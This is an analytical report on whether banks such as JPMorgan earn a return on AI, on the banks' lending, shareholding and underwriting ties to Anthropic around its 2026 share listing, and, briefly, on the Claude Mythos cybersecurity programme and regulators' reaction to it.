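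There are good reasons to expect some software companies to fail. If programming becomes cheap, customers can write simple software themselves, and new competitors can copy an established product. Companies that charge per user may also sell fewer subscriptions, because a customer whose agent does the work of five analysts may need five fewer.

Some of the companies around Anthropic's finance products have assets that help protect them from being replaced by AI. FactSet, Moody's and PitchBook own data that an AI model cannot produce for itself and that an agent needs as much as a human analyst does. They may still be able to sell that data even if people stop viewing it in the companies' own software. FIS has access to banks' core systems and knows the regulations. A company that mainly arranges a customer's own documents conveniently has much less protection.

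Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how Hebbia, which makes AI software for checking investments, tests each new Claude model on financial questions before it replaces the old one. Claude Fable 5 passed two of these tests by the widest margin Hebbia's researcher had measured. Each better model improves Hebbia's product at little cost to the company, but it also improves what Anthropic can sell directly to the same investors. So Hebbia has to keep adding something customers can't get from Claude alone, such as its own tests or knowledge of how investors work.

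Anthropic has said that it wants to improve results for its customers, not replace them. But *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (PYMNTS, December 2026) reported that some banks fear that sharing specialist knowledge with AI developers could help train future competitors. Anthropic promises not to train on customers' data by default, which addresses part of this concern, but the promise doesn't cover knowledge that banks agree to share to make the models better at finance. Banks are in a stronger position than most software companies because they can refuse to share this knowledge and still use Claude.

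## Whether banks earn a return on AI

Dimon's investment test and Amodei's revenue forecasts both assume that customers get more out of AI than they pay for it. Banks publish many figures about their use of AI, but few are about money. Most give the hours that employees think they save, a model's accuracy in a test, or the number of people with access to it. Time savings, accuracy and wider access produce a return only if the bank then spends less, earns more or avoids losses.

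### JPMorgan's $2 billion

In October 2025, Dimon gave one of the few available dollar figures when he said that JPMorgan spent $2 billion a year on AI and saved about as much. Hoffman (2025), in *JPMorgan offers an answer to big AI question*, welcomed the disclosure because so few large companies had said what they were buying, but found him vague on details. Dimon's *CEO Letter to Shareholders 2025* (2026) reports revenue of $185.6 billion and net income of $57.0 billion for the year, so the savings were only about 1% of revenue.

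Other sources define the $2 billion differently. Lichtenberg described it as cost savings or new revenue. London Loves Tech's *JPMorgan Chase out in front* quotes Daniel Pinto, then the bank's president, as saying AI-driven benefits were "heading more towards $2 billion", up from an earlier estimate of $1 billion. The consultancy BRG's *AI in Financial Institutions Report 2026* put the savings at $1.5 billion, including those from fraud prevention and trading. Savings from fraud prevention are an estimate of what criminals would otherwise have stolen, whereas a lower wage bill shows up in the bank's accounts.

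A bank that spends $2 billion to save $2 billion appears to break even. The return could be much better, because some of the spending builds systems that will save money for years. If half of the $2 billion went on running existing systems and half on building new ones, the existing systems would be saving $2 billion a year for $1 billion. The return could also be worse, because the spending figure may leave out some costs. At the Fortune conference that month, Dimon said JPMorgan spent a lot of money getting its data into a form that AI could use, and added, "We're not measuring how much it costs."

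Much of the saving probably comes from older kinds of AI. At an investor meeting in February 2026, Barnum, the chief financial officer, said machine learning and analytical AI had been improving revenue and costs for many years, particularly in marketing and fraud detection. These systems generally need far less computing power than the models Anthropic sells, so their success is weak evidence that the data centres now under construction will earn back their cost.

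### What shareholders can check

Mike Mayo, a bank analyst at Wells Fargo, has tried repeatedly to get more detail. When JPMorgan confirmed in January 2026 that its costs would rise by $9 billion during the year, Mayo asked how much of the total was for AI and what the bank had gained so far. Kawa, in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon on the bank’s plans to boost spending*, reports that Dimon refused to itemise the spending because doing so would help competitors, and told shareholders they would have to "trust me". Kawa wondered whether Dimon had few examples ready, but a bank that had found a very profitable use for AI would also have a good reason to keep quiet. The refusal is not evidence either way, and it leaves outsiders unable to check the $2 billion.

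Mayo tried again in February and asked for a scorecard. Dimon replied that the bank calculates a net present value for AI projects, meaning the value today of a project's future gains minus its costs. In JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update Transcript* (2026), he said some projects raised revenue, some avoided costs and some reduced risk and fraud, but he gave no totals. Earlier in the session he had said that spending $30 million on payments technology could add $60 million to $70 million of revenue a year. Even if half of that revenue went on costs, the project would pay for itself in about a year. But Dimon chose this favourable example himself, and he did not say that it involved AI.

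JPMorgan gave more modest figures at the same meeting. It planned to spend $19.8 billion on technology in 2026, 10% more than the year before. It had identified about $600 million in efficiencies, or 3% of that budget, and Barnum attributed only some of them to AI. The AI boom was also raising the bank's hardware costs, because shortages had pushed up the price of memory. The consumer bank's operations employees each handled 6% more accounts than a year earlier, but Barnum did not say how much of the improvement came from AI. According to JPMorganChase's *Company Update LOB QA Transcript*, Doug Petno, a co-head of the investment bank, saw "real productivity gains" from AI among its bankers and sales staff but gave no numbers.

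Barnum also said JPMorgan had doubled the number of AI uses in production. By July there were almost 1,000, according to Benzinga's transcript of the earnings call, but Dimon said 50 of them were really important. A bank could double the total again by adding hundreds of minor uses and gain very little.

NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained* reports that Barnum told analysts in October that productivity gains from generative AI were growing, particularly in software engineering and internal operations, but were not yet materially visible in the bank's earnings. This is the most informative statement because he can see the internal figures and has no obvious reason to understate the gains.

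Outsiders cannot learn much about returns on AI from bank earnings. In the third quarter of 2026 JPMorgan's expenses rose 12% and its revenue 8%, and technology was one of several causes of the higher costs, along with pay and marketing, according to RTTNews' *JPMorgan Q3 Net Profit Up 6%* (2026). Between February and July the bank raised its forecast of costs for the year from $105 billion to $107.5 billion, mainly because its trading and investment-banking businesses were so busy. That $2.5 billion increase was larger than the total JPMorgan claimed to save with AI, so a real saving of $2 billion could easily go unnoticed in the accounts.

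JPMorgan's payments for tokens are also small. In July, Barnum called them "a trivial number" for the first half of the year. He expected them to rise sharply in the second half but still be trivial for the full year. Most of the bank's AI spending must therefore go on other things, presumably staff, data and software. Despite the small token payments, the bank was already advising its staff to think twice about how they used AI, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026).

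The low running cost helps the bank's return, because the tool does not have to save much to be worth having. It is less encouraging for the companies building data centres, which need customers like JPMorgan to spend far more on computing power. If they do, the bank's return will be harder to earn.

### Four hours a week

Dimon also told investors in February that 150,000 employees used the bank's internal AI platform every week and thought it saved them four hours a day. The official transcript corrects this to four hours a week, a fifth of the spoken figure.

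Four hours a week for 150,000 people is 600,000 hours. If an hour of an employee's time costs the bank $80, those hours would be worth $48 million a week, or about $2.3 billion over a 48-week working year, which is more than all the savings JPMorgan claims from AI. But Dimon said that the bank does not count them in its calculations because they are "too vague", and that it had not seen them reduce headcount.

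He was right to be careful. Employees notice when AI drafts a document in two minutes, but may forget the twenty minutes they spent correcting it. Any time they do save can go into better work, more work or longer breaks, and only some of these benefit the bank. An analyst who finishes a report on Thursday instead of Friday adds nothing to profits unless the client pays for speed or the analyst does something useful on Friday.

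Leaving the hours out entirely is probably too strict, though, because staff at a busy bank usually have other work waiting, and some of it earns money. If even a quarter of the reported time went into useful work, that time would be worth nearly $600 million a year at the same hourly cost, probably much more than the bank pays for tokens. JPMorgan could check this by comparing how much work teams finish before and after they start using the platform.

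### Beer's two kinds of spending

Lori Beer, JPMorgan's chief information officer, said on the closing panel in May that the bank does not expect all its AI spending to show a return soon. According to AI4FIs, she divided the spending into two categories. The first is foundational and covers the controls that keep models safe and secure, the systems that coordinate agents, and staff training. JPMorgan considers this spending essential and did not try to prove a return on it within eighteen months. The second is for applications that use this foundation to bring in revenue. JPMorgan requires spending on these to be justified and tracks their returns closely.

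Separating the cost of AI applications from the cost of their shared foundation can make AI look more profitable than it is. Suppose a bank runs ten applications that each cost $50 million a year and bring in $80 million, a 60% return. If the shared foundation costs another $400 million a year, the bank spends $900 million to bring in $800 million, and loses money even though every application passed its test.

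The same example shows why a bank might sensibly accept the loss for a while. If it later runs twenty such applications on the same foundation, it spends $1.4 billion and gains $1.6 billion. If it had demanded an early return from the foundation, it would never have reached the second ten. The bank also can't divide the foundation's cost fairly among the first few applications, because nobody knows yet how many others will share it. Some of the spending is unavoidable, since a bank can't responsibly give an agent access to customers' accounts without security controls.

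Beer's approach is therefore compatible with Dimon's investment test, provided that the bank eventually applies the test to the whole programme. Eighteen months is a short time to rebuild a large bank's systems, so a longer deadline would be reasonable, but without any deadline, no result could show that the foundation was a mistake. The bank also shouldn't treat the foundation as a one-time expense, because new models need new controls and new training. Dimon's remark about data is more worrying than Beer's policy, because a bank can work out its return years later only if it recorded its costs.

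### What AIG, Goldman Sachs, Allianz and BNY reported

Anthropic chose the customers who appeared at the briefing, so the audience was unlikely to hear about failed projects. Peter Zaffino of AIG gave the most precise figure. His team had tested Claude on insurance claims without adapting it to AIG's work and found it 88% as accurate as a human expert, Lichtenberg reported.

How good that result is depends on the expert's accuracy. If the expert gets 95 claims in 100 right, Claude gets about 84 right and makes more than three times as many mistakes. If the expert gets only 80 right, Claude gets about 70 right and makes one and a half times as many mistakes. The published account doesn't give the expert's score, the number or type of claims, or how serious Claude's mistakes were. Underpaying a claim by $50 is a small error, but wrongly refusing to pay for a house that burned down could lead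 to a lawsuit.

An accuracy score doesn't measure return either. At the same accuracy, AIG could make or lose money depending on how it organised the checking. Suppose a claim costs $100 to process and Claude cuts that to $50, but 12 more claims in every 100 go wrong, at an average cost of $500 each. The extra mistakes cost an average of $60 per claim processed, so the insurer loses $10 per claim. If a person checks every decision for $20 and catches three quarters of the extra mistakes, the rest cost $15 per claim and the insurer gains $15 per claim.

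The test result is a useful minimum, because AIG could improve on it by giving Claude the company's own rules and past claims, and the models on sale by the end of 2026 were better than the one it had tested by May. Zaffino pointed out that the claims experts may also improve by working with the model. He also said that his leadership team would have voted 13 to 1 against his AI plans, but that going ahead had put AIG in a better position. He may be right, but the published accounts contain no financial results to show it.

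Marco Argenti of Goldman Sachs described a plan to adopt AI in three waves: coding, operations and decision-making. The first covers the technology staff, about a third of the firm. He said Goldman was adopting AI about ten times as fast as companies had adopted Amazon's cloud service. Investors can infer from this how quickly Goldman is spending money on AI, but not what return it earns.

The returns also become harder to measure with each wave. Goldman can measure how much software its engineers finish and what it costs to settle a trade. But it may take years to tell whether an investment decision was good, and luck can easily hide the effect of better judgement. Goldman may therefore never accurately measure the gains Argenti expects to be largest.

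Allianz's 50,000 Cowork accounts will give that many people access to Claude, but the figure does not measure how many use it every day or whether they settle claims faster. It is still some evidence that Allianz finds Claude useful, because the company committed to a wider programme only after its engineers had become more productive. But those first gains were in engineering, where AI is strongest, and gains in claims may be smaller.

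BNY has gone furthest in treating agents as staff. Its "digital coworkers" are listed in the company's address book and take assignments as employees do. That could make returns easier to measure, because a bank that gives an agent a specific job can compare the agent's cost and error rate with those of the people who did the job before. Without that comparison, the listings show only that BNY has given agents work, not whether it earns a return on them.

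### Surveys of banks and other companies

JPMorgan tells investors more about its AI returns than most banks do. Evident, a research company that ranks 50 large banks on their use of AI, found in 2025 that 32 of them had published some effect for at least one use, up from 26 the year before, according to BetaNews' *US companies dominate as banks race to adopt AI*. Only eight gave an estimate for the whole bank, and three, JPMorgan, BNP Paribas and DBS, reported both actual and expected gains. Banks had published some measure of results for fewer than a third of their generative AI uses, according to Finadium's *Evident*.

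Banks usually publish their successes, so the results they leave out are probably worse on average. Some results are missing for reasons other than poor performance, such as a project being too new. The banks in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Banking Q1 2026* (2026) projected an average of $177 million in AI spending, a third more than in the previous quarter's survey, even though they had trouble measuring returns. BRG likewise found that returns an auditor could verify were still hard to find.

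JPMorgan spends about eleven times the average KPMG reports, so its results may not apply to other banks. It can spread the cost of controls and training over more than 300,000 employees, while a small bank needs many of the same controls for far fewer people.

The best-known evidence against returns is *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) famous for the claim that 95% of generative AI pilots had failed to produce a return. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They looked for a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and relied largely on what users and executives told them.

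The 95% includes organisations that never ran a pilot, so it differs from the usual summary. The researchers found that 60% of organisations had considered AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put such a tool into successful use. About one in four of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. About 40% of organisations had put general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT into use, a much higher share.

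The study had other weaknesses. People who attend industry conferences are not a representative sample, and six months after a pilot is too soon to judge a project that changes how a company works. The research dates from the first half of 2025, when models were much weaker than those banks use now. The group behind it also develops technology for AI agents and recommended that companies buy more adaptable AI systems. The report is still fair evidence that many early projects failed, but it can't support a precise failure rate.

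Dimon's remark in October 2025 about not calculating every efficiency too carefully was a reply to this study. He said that when he called other chief executives, most of their AI projects "actually work", though some had been disappointed. He did not criticise the study's method. His calls are weak evidence, since executives who have spent heavily on AI are unlikely to admit to him that they wasted the money. His point about timing is better, because a company that spends its first year organising data would look like a failure after six months but might be a success after three years.

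McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that after another year the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was still 37%. This is a low bar, because a company that saved a few thousand dollars could answer yes. The models had improved a lot in the meantime, and if better models were enough on their own, more companies should have started to see some effect. The flat share does not prove that returns had stalled, since the companies that already benefited may have been gaining more.

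At the briefing, Beer offered a likely explanation, a "capability overhang" in which AI can already do much more than organisations can absorb. A bank that gives its staff a better model but keeps the same approvals, forms and meetings will save a little time at each step and finish the work only slightly sooner. If she is right, returns depend more on how quickly companies reorganise than on how quickly Anthropic improves Claude, and reorganising takes years.

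### From one bank to the whole economy

At the briefing, Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory forecast an extra 1.8 percentage points of annual productivity growth, which over ten years would raise output per hour to about 19% above what it would otherwise have been. He compared the pace to the productivity boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. He also reported that people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks in roughly half of American jobs, up from a third of jobs a year earlier. That is evidence of fast adoption, but someone can use AI for a task without finishing it any sooner.

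JPMorgan's figures allow a rough check on the forecast. The 600,000 hours a week attributed to its users are a little under 5% of the total working time of its roughly 317,000 employees, assuming a 40-hour week. If all those hours were really saved and spent on equally useful work, the bank's output per hour would rise by about 5%, equal to nearly three years of the gains McCrory forecasts. A large company that adopts AI quickly could therefore plausibly achieve gains of the size he predicts. But the calculation relies on hours that Dimon gives no credit to, and for his forecast to hold, the whole economy would have to keep up with one of the richest and most technically advanced banks in the world.

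The economist Jason Furman was much less impressed by the results so far. In November 2026 he called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". McCrory's forecast could still hold because it covers a decade, but a slow start makes it harder to reach. If the extra growth is only 0.5 points a year for the first three years, it has to average almost 2.4 points for the remaining seven to produce the same total. That could happen, because companies have to build the foundations Beer described before the gains come. In his April 2026 letter, quoted in Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase CEO Dimon*, Dimon also predicted a "huge positive impact on productivity" only "in the long run".

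Furman's assessment fits the evidence from banks better than McCrory's forecast does. McKinsey's share had not changed, and Barnum could not yet see a material effect on JPMorgan's earnings. JPMorgan probably earns back what it spends on AI overall, largely because of older systems for fraud and marketing. It has good evidence that generative AI is useful and growing signs that it improves productivity, but no published proof that it earns a profit.

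It will take some time to settle the disagreement using national statistics, because productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. A single good year would prove little. If growth averaged around 3.5% from 2027 to 2029, about double its recent rate, McCrory's forecast would look sound. If it stayed below 2%, his forecast could come true only if growth in the second half of the decade were implausibly strong.

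### How a bank could find out

A bank could get an answer sooner by running an experiment. It would take a few hundred similar teams, for example in claims or account services, and choose half of them at random to receive an AI agent a year before the others. It would then compare the two groups on the full cost of each completed case, including tokens, the employees who check the agent's work, mistakes that come to light months later, and a fair share of Beer's foundational spending. Choosing at random matters because teams that volunteer for new tools may already be the most productive.

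The comparison would also show whether the saved hours were valuable, for example because teams with AI completed more cases or needed less overtime. If those teams reported saving four hours a week but completed the same number of cases at the same cost and quality, the hours were worth little. For fraud detection, the bank could keep its old system on a small random sample of payments and compare losses there with losses on the payments AI screened, so it wouldn't have to guess how much criminals would have stolen.

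Zaffino's advice makes the return harder to measure. He told the panel that introducing AI in many places at once had worked better for AIG than running one pilot after another. That may well be the fastest way to use a good tool, but once every team has it, the company can't compare them with teams that don't. Withholding the tool from a tenth of the teams for a year would preserve the comparison and sacrifice little of the benefit.

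Such an experiment measures what AI saves a bank before competition forces it to pass some of the gain on to customers. To learn what shareholders keep, the bank would also have to track prices and profits for several years. But the experiment alone would provide far better evidence than anything JPMorgan has published. JPMorgan could answer Mayo by releasing only the total cost and the total gain, without showing competitors how its systems work.

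## The banks' financial ties to Anthropic

Without figures of that kind, outsiders have to rely partly on what bank executives say about AI, and their banks were doing several kinds of business with Anthropic. When Dimon appeared at the briefing on 5 May 2026, JPMorgan was a customer, lender and shareholder of Anthropic. Goldman Sachs, whose chief information officer spoke on the closing panel, was also a customer, lender and shareholder, and had announced a joint venture with Anthropic the day before. The two banks did not sell Anthropic's shares to the public until November.

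| Tie to Anthropic | JPMorgan Chase | Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | From May 2025 | From May 2025 |
| Shareholder | By February 2026 | By September 2025 |
| Customer | Before the briefing | Before the briefing |
| Partner in the joint venture | No | From 4 May 2026 |
| Underwriter of the share sale | November 2026 | November 2026 |

### Customers

In May, twenty of Anthropic's fifty largest customers (40%) were financial institutions. That figure doesn't show how much they spent, and all twenty could have been near the bottom of the list. Revenue is better evidence that finance matters to Anthropic. According to CNA, the industry ranked second by business revenue, behind technology companies.

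Anthropic's October share prospectus does not seem to have updated either figure. Muppidi and Hirsch and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) both describe Anthropic's customers by size but do not give finance's share. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each, up from just over 950 the year before, so finance's share of the top fifty could easily have risen or fallen.

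JPMorgan is probably not among the five unnamed customers that provided a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Those five paid an average of about $1.7 billion each in nine months, and JPMorgan's finance chief called the bank's spending on tokens trivial. A customer with a small bill has little reason to exaggerate, because it wants low prices and gains nothing when its supplier's shares go up. If JPMorgan had only been a customer, Dimon would have been nearly disinterested.

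### Loans and shares

In May 2025, JPMorgan and Goldman were among seven banks that gave Anthropic a five-year, $2.5 billion revolving credit facility. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $2.5B in debt to finance growth investments* (2025) explains that the company can borrow, repay and borrow again. A lender does not share in a borrower's growth, but it can lose money if the borrower fails. The two banks had also joined a $4 billion credit line for OpenAI in October 2024, according to SFNet's *Anthropic Closes $2.5 Billion Credit Facility* (2025). As a lender, JPMorgan therefore needed both companies to stay solvent and had no particular reason to favour Anthropic.

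Both banks have invested in Anthropic, so they stand to gain if its value rises. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) named JPMorgan as a significant investor in a $30 billion funding round that valued the company at $380 billion. Goldman's growth-equity business also took part, having already invested in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Anthropic Raises $13B Series F at $183B Post-money Valuation* (2025).

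JPMorgan bought its Anthropic shares partly through its Security and Resiliency Initiative, a ten-year programme to finance industries important to American national security. At launch, the bank planned to invest up to $10 billion of its own money directly in companies (JPMorganChase, 2025). The Daily Upside's *Mines, Missiles, Robots* calls this a departure for a bank that had stopped taking direct stakes in growth companies in 2014, and quotes Dimon as saying that the programme was "100% commercial". By the time of the briefing, the Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which made it an awkward holding for a national-security programme.

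Anthropic did not say how much each investor had paid, but even a small stake would have mattered more to JPMorgan than its later fee for selling the company's shares. On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced a valuation of $965 billion, including $65 billion of new money. The existing shares were therefore worth about $900 billion, or 2.4 times the February valuation. If the company had issued few other shares in between, a $40 million stake would have gained about $55 million in fifteen weeks, roughly what JPMorgan earned in November as an underwriter. The May announcement does not list JPMorgan or Goldman among the significant investors. This is weak evidence that they had lost interest, since they already owned shares and may have bought smaller amounts.

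JPMorgan's stake was public, but neither Lichtenberg's main report on the briefing nor CNA's mentions it. Lichtenberg lists the bank among the companies using Claude and describes Goldman's part in the joint venture. A reader of either article would have seen Dimon only as a satisfied customer.

### The joint venture

On 4 May, Anthropic announced a new company with Goldman and two private-equity firms, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. JPMorgan was not among the backers. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman reportedly have stakes of about $300 million each, and Goldman has $150 million. The other investors, which included Apollo and the venture-capital firm Sequoia, would account for the remaining $450 million or so of the $1.5 billion total. Fortune (2026) took the total from the Wall Street Journal, and Anthropic had not confirmed it.

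The new company earns money by installing AI in other businesses. It sends a few engineers, who look for the work where Claude would help most, build a system around the customer's existing procedures and then maintain it. Mint's *Anthropic partners with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs in $1.5 billion push* lists community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as typical customers, which could benefit from AI but have too few specialists to set it up themselves. A group of clinics, for example, might want a tool that prepares insurance paperwork so that doctors have more time for patients. Anthropic can profit from both its share of the new company and the customer's continuing payments for Claude.

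The venture's first customers were to include companies that its investors control. This would help it grow quickly, because Blackstone can introduce it to hundreds of businesses, but sales to those businesses are weaker evidence of demand than sales to other companies. Blackstone still has little reason to impose useless AI on them. If ownership matches the reported stakes, Blackstone owns a fifth of the venture. If one of Blackstone's companies paid the venture $5 million, of which $1 million was profit, Blackstone's share of that profit would be $200,000, far less than the company would lose if the system didn't work.

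Goldman's position is slightly different because it also manages other people's money. Marc Nachmann, who runs Goldman's asset and wealth management business, called the venture "a compelling investment opportunity for our clients" in Anthropic's announcement. Some of the $150 million therefore probably belongs to clients, who take the risk while Goldman earns fees for managing it.

The venture has expanded mainly by buying other firms. On 21 May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the venture had bought Fractional AI, whose engineers became the core of the business. In July, Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced the venture's name, Ode with Anthropic. *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* (Hornstein) reports that it made its first acquisition under that name in August. *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) describes Ode's approach as "Claude-first",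 with rivals' models used where Claude is unsuitable. That flexibility should reassure customers who worry about getting advice from a company that Anthropic partly owns.

Ode's chief executive, Chris Taylor, said it was easy to imagine a trillion-dollar company if Ode performed well. A trillion dollars would be almost 700 times what investors reportedly put in. Ode also has strong competition. Accenture, Deloitte and PwC already install Claude for large companies. On the day Anthropic announced the venture, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had raised $4 billion for a similar one, with partners who have access to more than 2,000 companies.

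### Lending to win a place in the share sale

In August 2026, Anthropic was planning to go public and arranging another credit line. Mint's *Anthropic may expand credit line beyond $10 billion* reported that several banks were interested in lending because they hoped for a role in the share sale. Anthropic asked the most active lenders for about $1.25 billion each. A bank that lends more usually earns higher fees on the loan and can expect a larger role in the share sale.

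newmoney's *Anthropic* later put the credit line at $15 billion and said it was nearly complete. Morgan Stanley was leading it, with important roles for Goldman, JPMorgan and Citigroup. The Greek site explains that companies usually settle such loans before they tell banks what part they will play in a listing. All four banks went on to get leading roles. With about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, Anthropic had little immediate need for the loan, although a reserve is useful to a company with such large compute commitments.

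If JPMorgan lent the full $1.25 billion, its $55 million from the share sale equaled 4.4% of the loan. A bank might accept poor terms on a loan to earn that much. It would also be reluctant to offend the borrower in the months before Anthropic chose its underwriters.

Dimon was willing to take that risk, at least on safety. *JPMorgan warnt* (Schneider, 2026) reports that in July he called the dangers of Claude Mythos a real problem, although his bank was one of the model's selected users. The remark shows some independence, but less than it might seem to, because warning that a model is dangerously powerful also praises its capabilities. A public complaint that Claude was overpriced would have been better evidence of independence.

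### The second conversation

On 13 November, Dimon interviewed Amodei before an audience at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, in an event that was also live-streamed. Anthropic had hosted their May appearance, and by November JPMorgan was one of 22 banks selling Anthropic's shares. NDTV Profit describes the conversation as part of the marketing for the listing, similar to an event with Elon Musk before SpaceX went public in June, but less lavish.

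The guests included well-known investors such as the hedge-fund manager Bill Ackman, who said afterwards that Amodei had impressed him. Many guests left with black JPMorgan gift bags, which one guest told Ghaffary and Forgash contained the prospectus. Amodei spoke about how hard it is to buy the right amount of compute and said that Anthropic wanted to "underpromise and overdeliver". Investors had already ordered about six times as many shares as were for sale, so the event probably mattered less for finding buyers than for making them comfortable with the price.

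JPMorgan led the marketing and allocation of shares to individual investors in the United States. Anthropic had considered reserving 15% to 20% of the shares for individuals worldwide, which would have been worth $12 billion to $16 billion at the offering's final size. Dimon's reputation is especially useful with these buyers. A large fund can have its own analysts read a 335-page prospectus, but someone investing $2,000 is more likely to rely on a famous banker's judgement.

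Goldman had the "lead-left" position, named after where the bank in charge appears on the prospectus cover. Morgan Stanley was the stabilisation agent, which can buy shares to support the price in the first days of trading. Citigroup coordinated sales to individuals abroad.

In the same week, Anthropic published an article about the use of Claude Code by JPMorgan employees who aren't software engineers. The bank was helping to sell the shares while Anthropic used it as an example of a successful customer. Both roles were public, so investors could take them into account, but the example was no longer independent evidence.

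### The listing and the fees

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company had proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share but charged $83, raising $81.3 billion. The shares rose 17% on the first day and fell 8.5% on the second, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). Within a week they were below $83, according to Terrats (2026) in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune.

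The underwriters of Anthropic's IPO shared about $550 million in fees. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO to generate $550 million in fees for Wall Street banks* estimates each bank's fee from the proportion of shares it agreed to underwrite.

| Bank | Share underwritten | Estimated fee |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 20.5% | $113 million |
| Morgan Stanley | 20.5% | $113 million |
| JPMorgan Chase | 10% | $55 million |
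| Citigroup | 10% | $55 million |
| Bank of America | 3% | $16.5 million |

The banks' fee was 0.68% of the money raised, compared with up to 7% on smaller listings. The banks also agreed to earn nothing on any extra shares they sold if demand was high. Some learned their fee only the night before trading began, according to Valle and Wang in *Wall Street banks set for banner year*. Anthropic told some banks to put no more than four people on the deal, and asked senior bankers to sign documents that would bar core members of their teams from working with rivals such as OpenAI for six months.

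The fee was trivial for JPMorgan, which takes in $55 million of revenue in less than three hours, and it is hard to believe that Dimon would risk his reputation for it. Valle and Wang list larger attractions, including prestige, share trading, future loans and managing the wealth of newly rich people. Anthropic's seven founders alone sold about $2 billion of shares in the listing.

The banks also decide which clients get shares at the offer price. Buyers at that price ended the first day with a paper gain of about $13.8 billion, 25 times the underwriters' fee. An underwriter therefore has a reason to keep the price low enough to please its clients, even while praising the company to them. This limits what it gains from exaggerating, because clients who lose money on one listing may not trust the bank with the next.

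An underwriter's fee doesn't depend on how the shares perform later. SpaceX sold shares at $135 in June, and they reached $201.80 within days but had fallen below the offer price by mid-July. The underwriters still kept about $500 million. Underwriters also earn more when many companies list, whether or not those companies are good investments. Banks' best recent year for new listings was 2021, when JPMorgan, Goldman and Morgan Stanley each earned more than $1 billion from them in the United States. Valle and Wang attribute that boom partly to near-zero interest rates and a wave of shell companies that went public before they had a business.

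### How far to discount the endorsement

JPMorgan is well placed to judge whether Claude is useful because its staff use it every day and the bank can compare it with other models. The bank also risked its own money by buying Anthropic shares in February, which suggests that Dimon's praise in May was sincere. But shareholders benefit when other people share their opinion of a company, so the investment is better evidence that JPMorgan believed the praise than that the praise was accurate.

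The bank knows much less about whether the whole industry's spending will earn a return, and it has the most to gain from optimism about that spending. It estimates that borrowing will cover $4.1 trillion of the build-out. If banks earned half a percent for arranging that debt, they would collect about $20 billion, almost forty times what Anthropic paid its underwriters. They would keep those fees even if AI revenue disappointed, and they could sell much of the debt to other investors, as JPMorgan was reportedly trying to do in November.

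The timing, however, suggests that JPMorgan's investment in Anthropic did not shape Dimon's view of AI. In October 2025, four months before Anthropic named the bank as an investor, he said that AI would probably pay off in total. The bank was already a lender to Anthropic, but its part of a $2.5 billion credit line was too small to explain his view of an entire industry. He also made two remarks that would not help sell shares in an AI company. He said that most people involved would not do well, and about two weeks after the briefing he warned of exuberance in the markets.

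The ties are more likely to have influenced what Dimon emphasised and where he said it. In May, on Anthropic's stage, he praised the technology and apparently left out his worries about share prices. In November, he interviewed Amodei while his bank was selling Anthropic's shares. Ghaffary and Forgash quote several of Amodei's answers but none of Dimon's questions, so readers cannot tell from their account how hard he pressed Amodei on Anthropic's $901 billion of commitments.

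Argenti's remarks for Goldman deserve less weight, because his bank had been a shareholder for longer, was a partner in Ode and later earned twice as much from the listing. But he spoke mainly about how Goldman uses AI, which he knows first-hand, and made no forecast about returns on data centres.

JPMorgan's refusal of some data-centre loans is better evidence about the data centres than Dimon's speeches, because a bad loan costs the bank money.

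## Cyberattacks and regulation: what the two men said and what followed

Sorkin opened the briefing by asking about the danger of a serious cyberattack, which would also cost JPMorgan money. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. JPMorgan was the only bank among the eleven launch partners, most of which were technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than forty other organisations got access.

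According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. Banks use much of the same software, so a criminal with a similar model could attack many of them at once.

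Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Powell called bank chief executives, including those of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, to their emergency meeting about Mythos. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the officials feared for the whole financial system and that the meeting was unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

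Dimon, who missed the meeting, had sounded calmer in April. On JPMorgan's earnings call, he said that Mythos created additional vulnerabilities but that the bank was "very well protected", according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*. He added that not everything banks rely on was equally well protected. Two weeks later in Oslo, after years of answering "geopolitics", he named cyber as his top concern (Pringle, 2026, *For years, the risk Jamie Dimon was most concerned about was geopolitics*). At Anthropic's briefing, he called the danger "very high risk".

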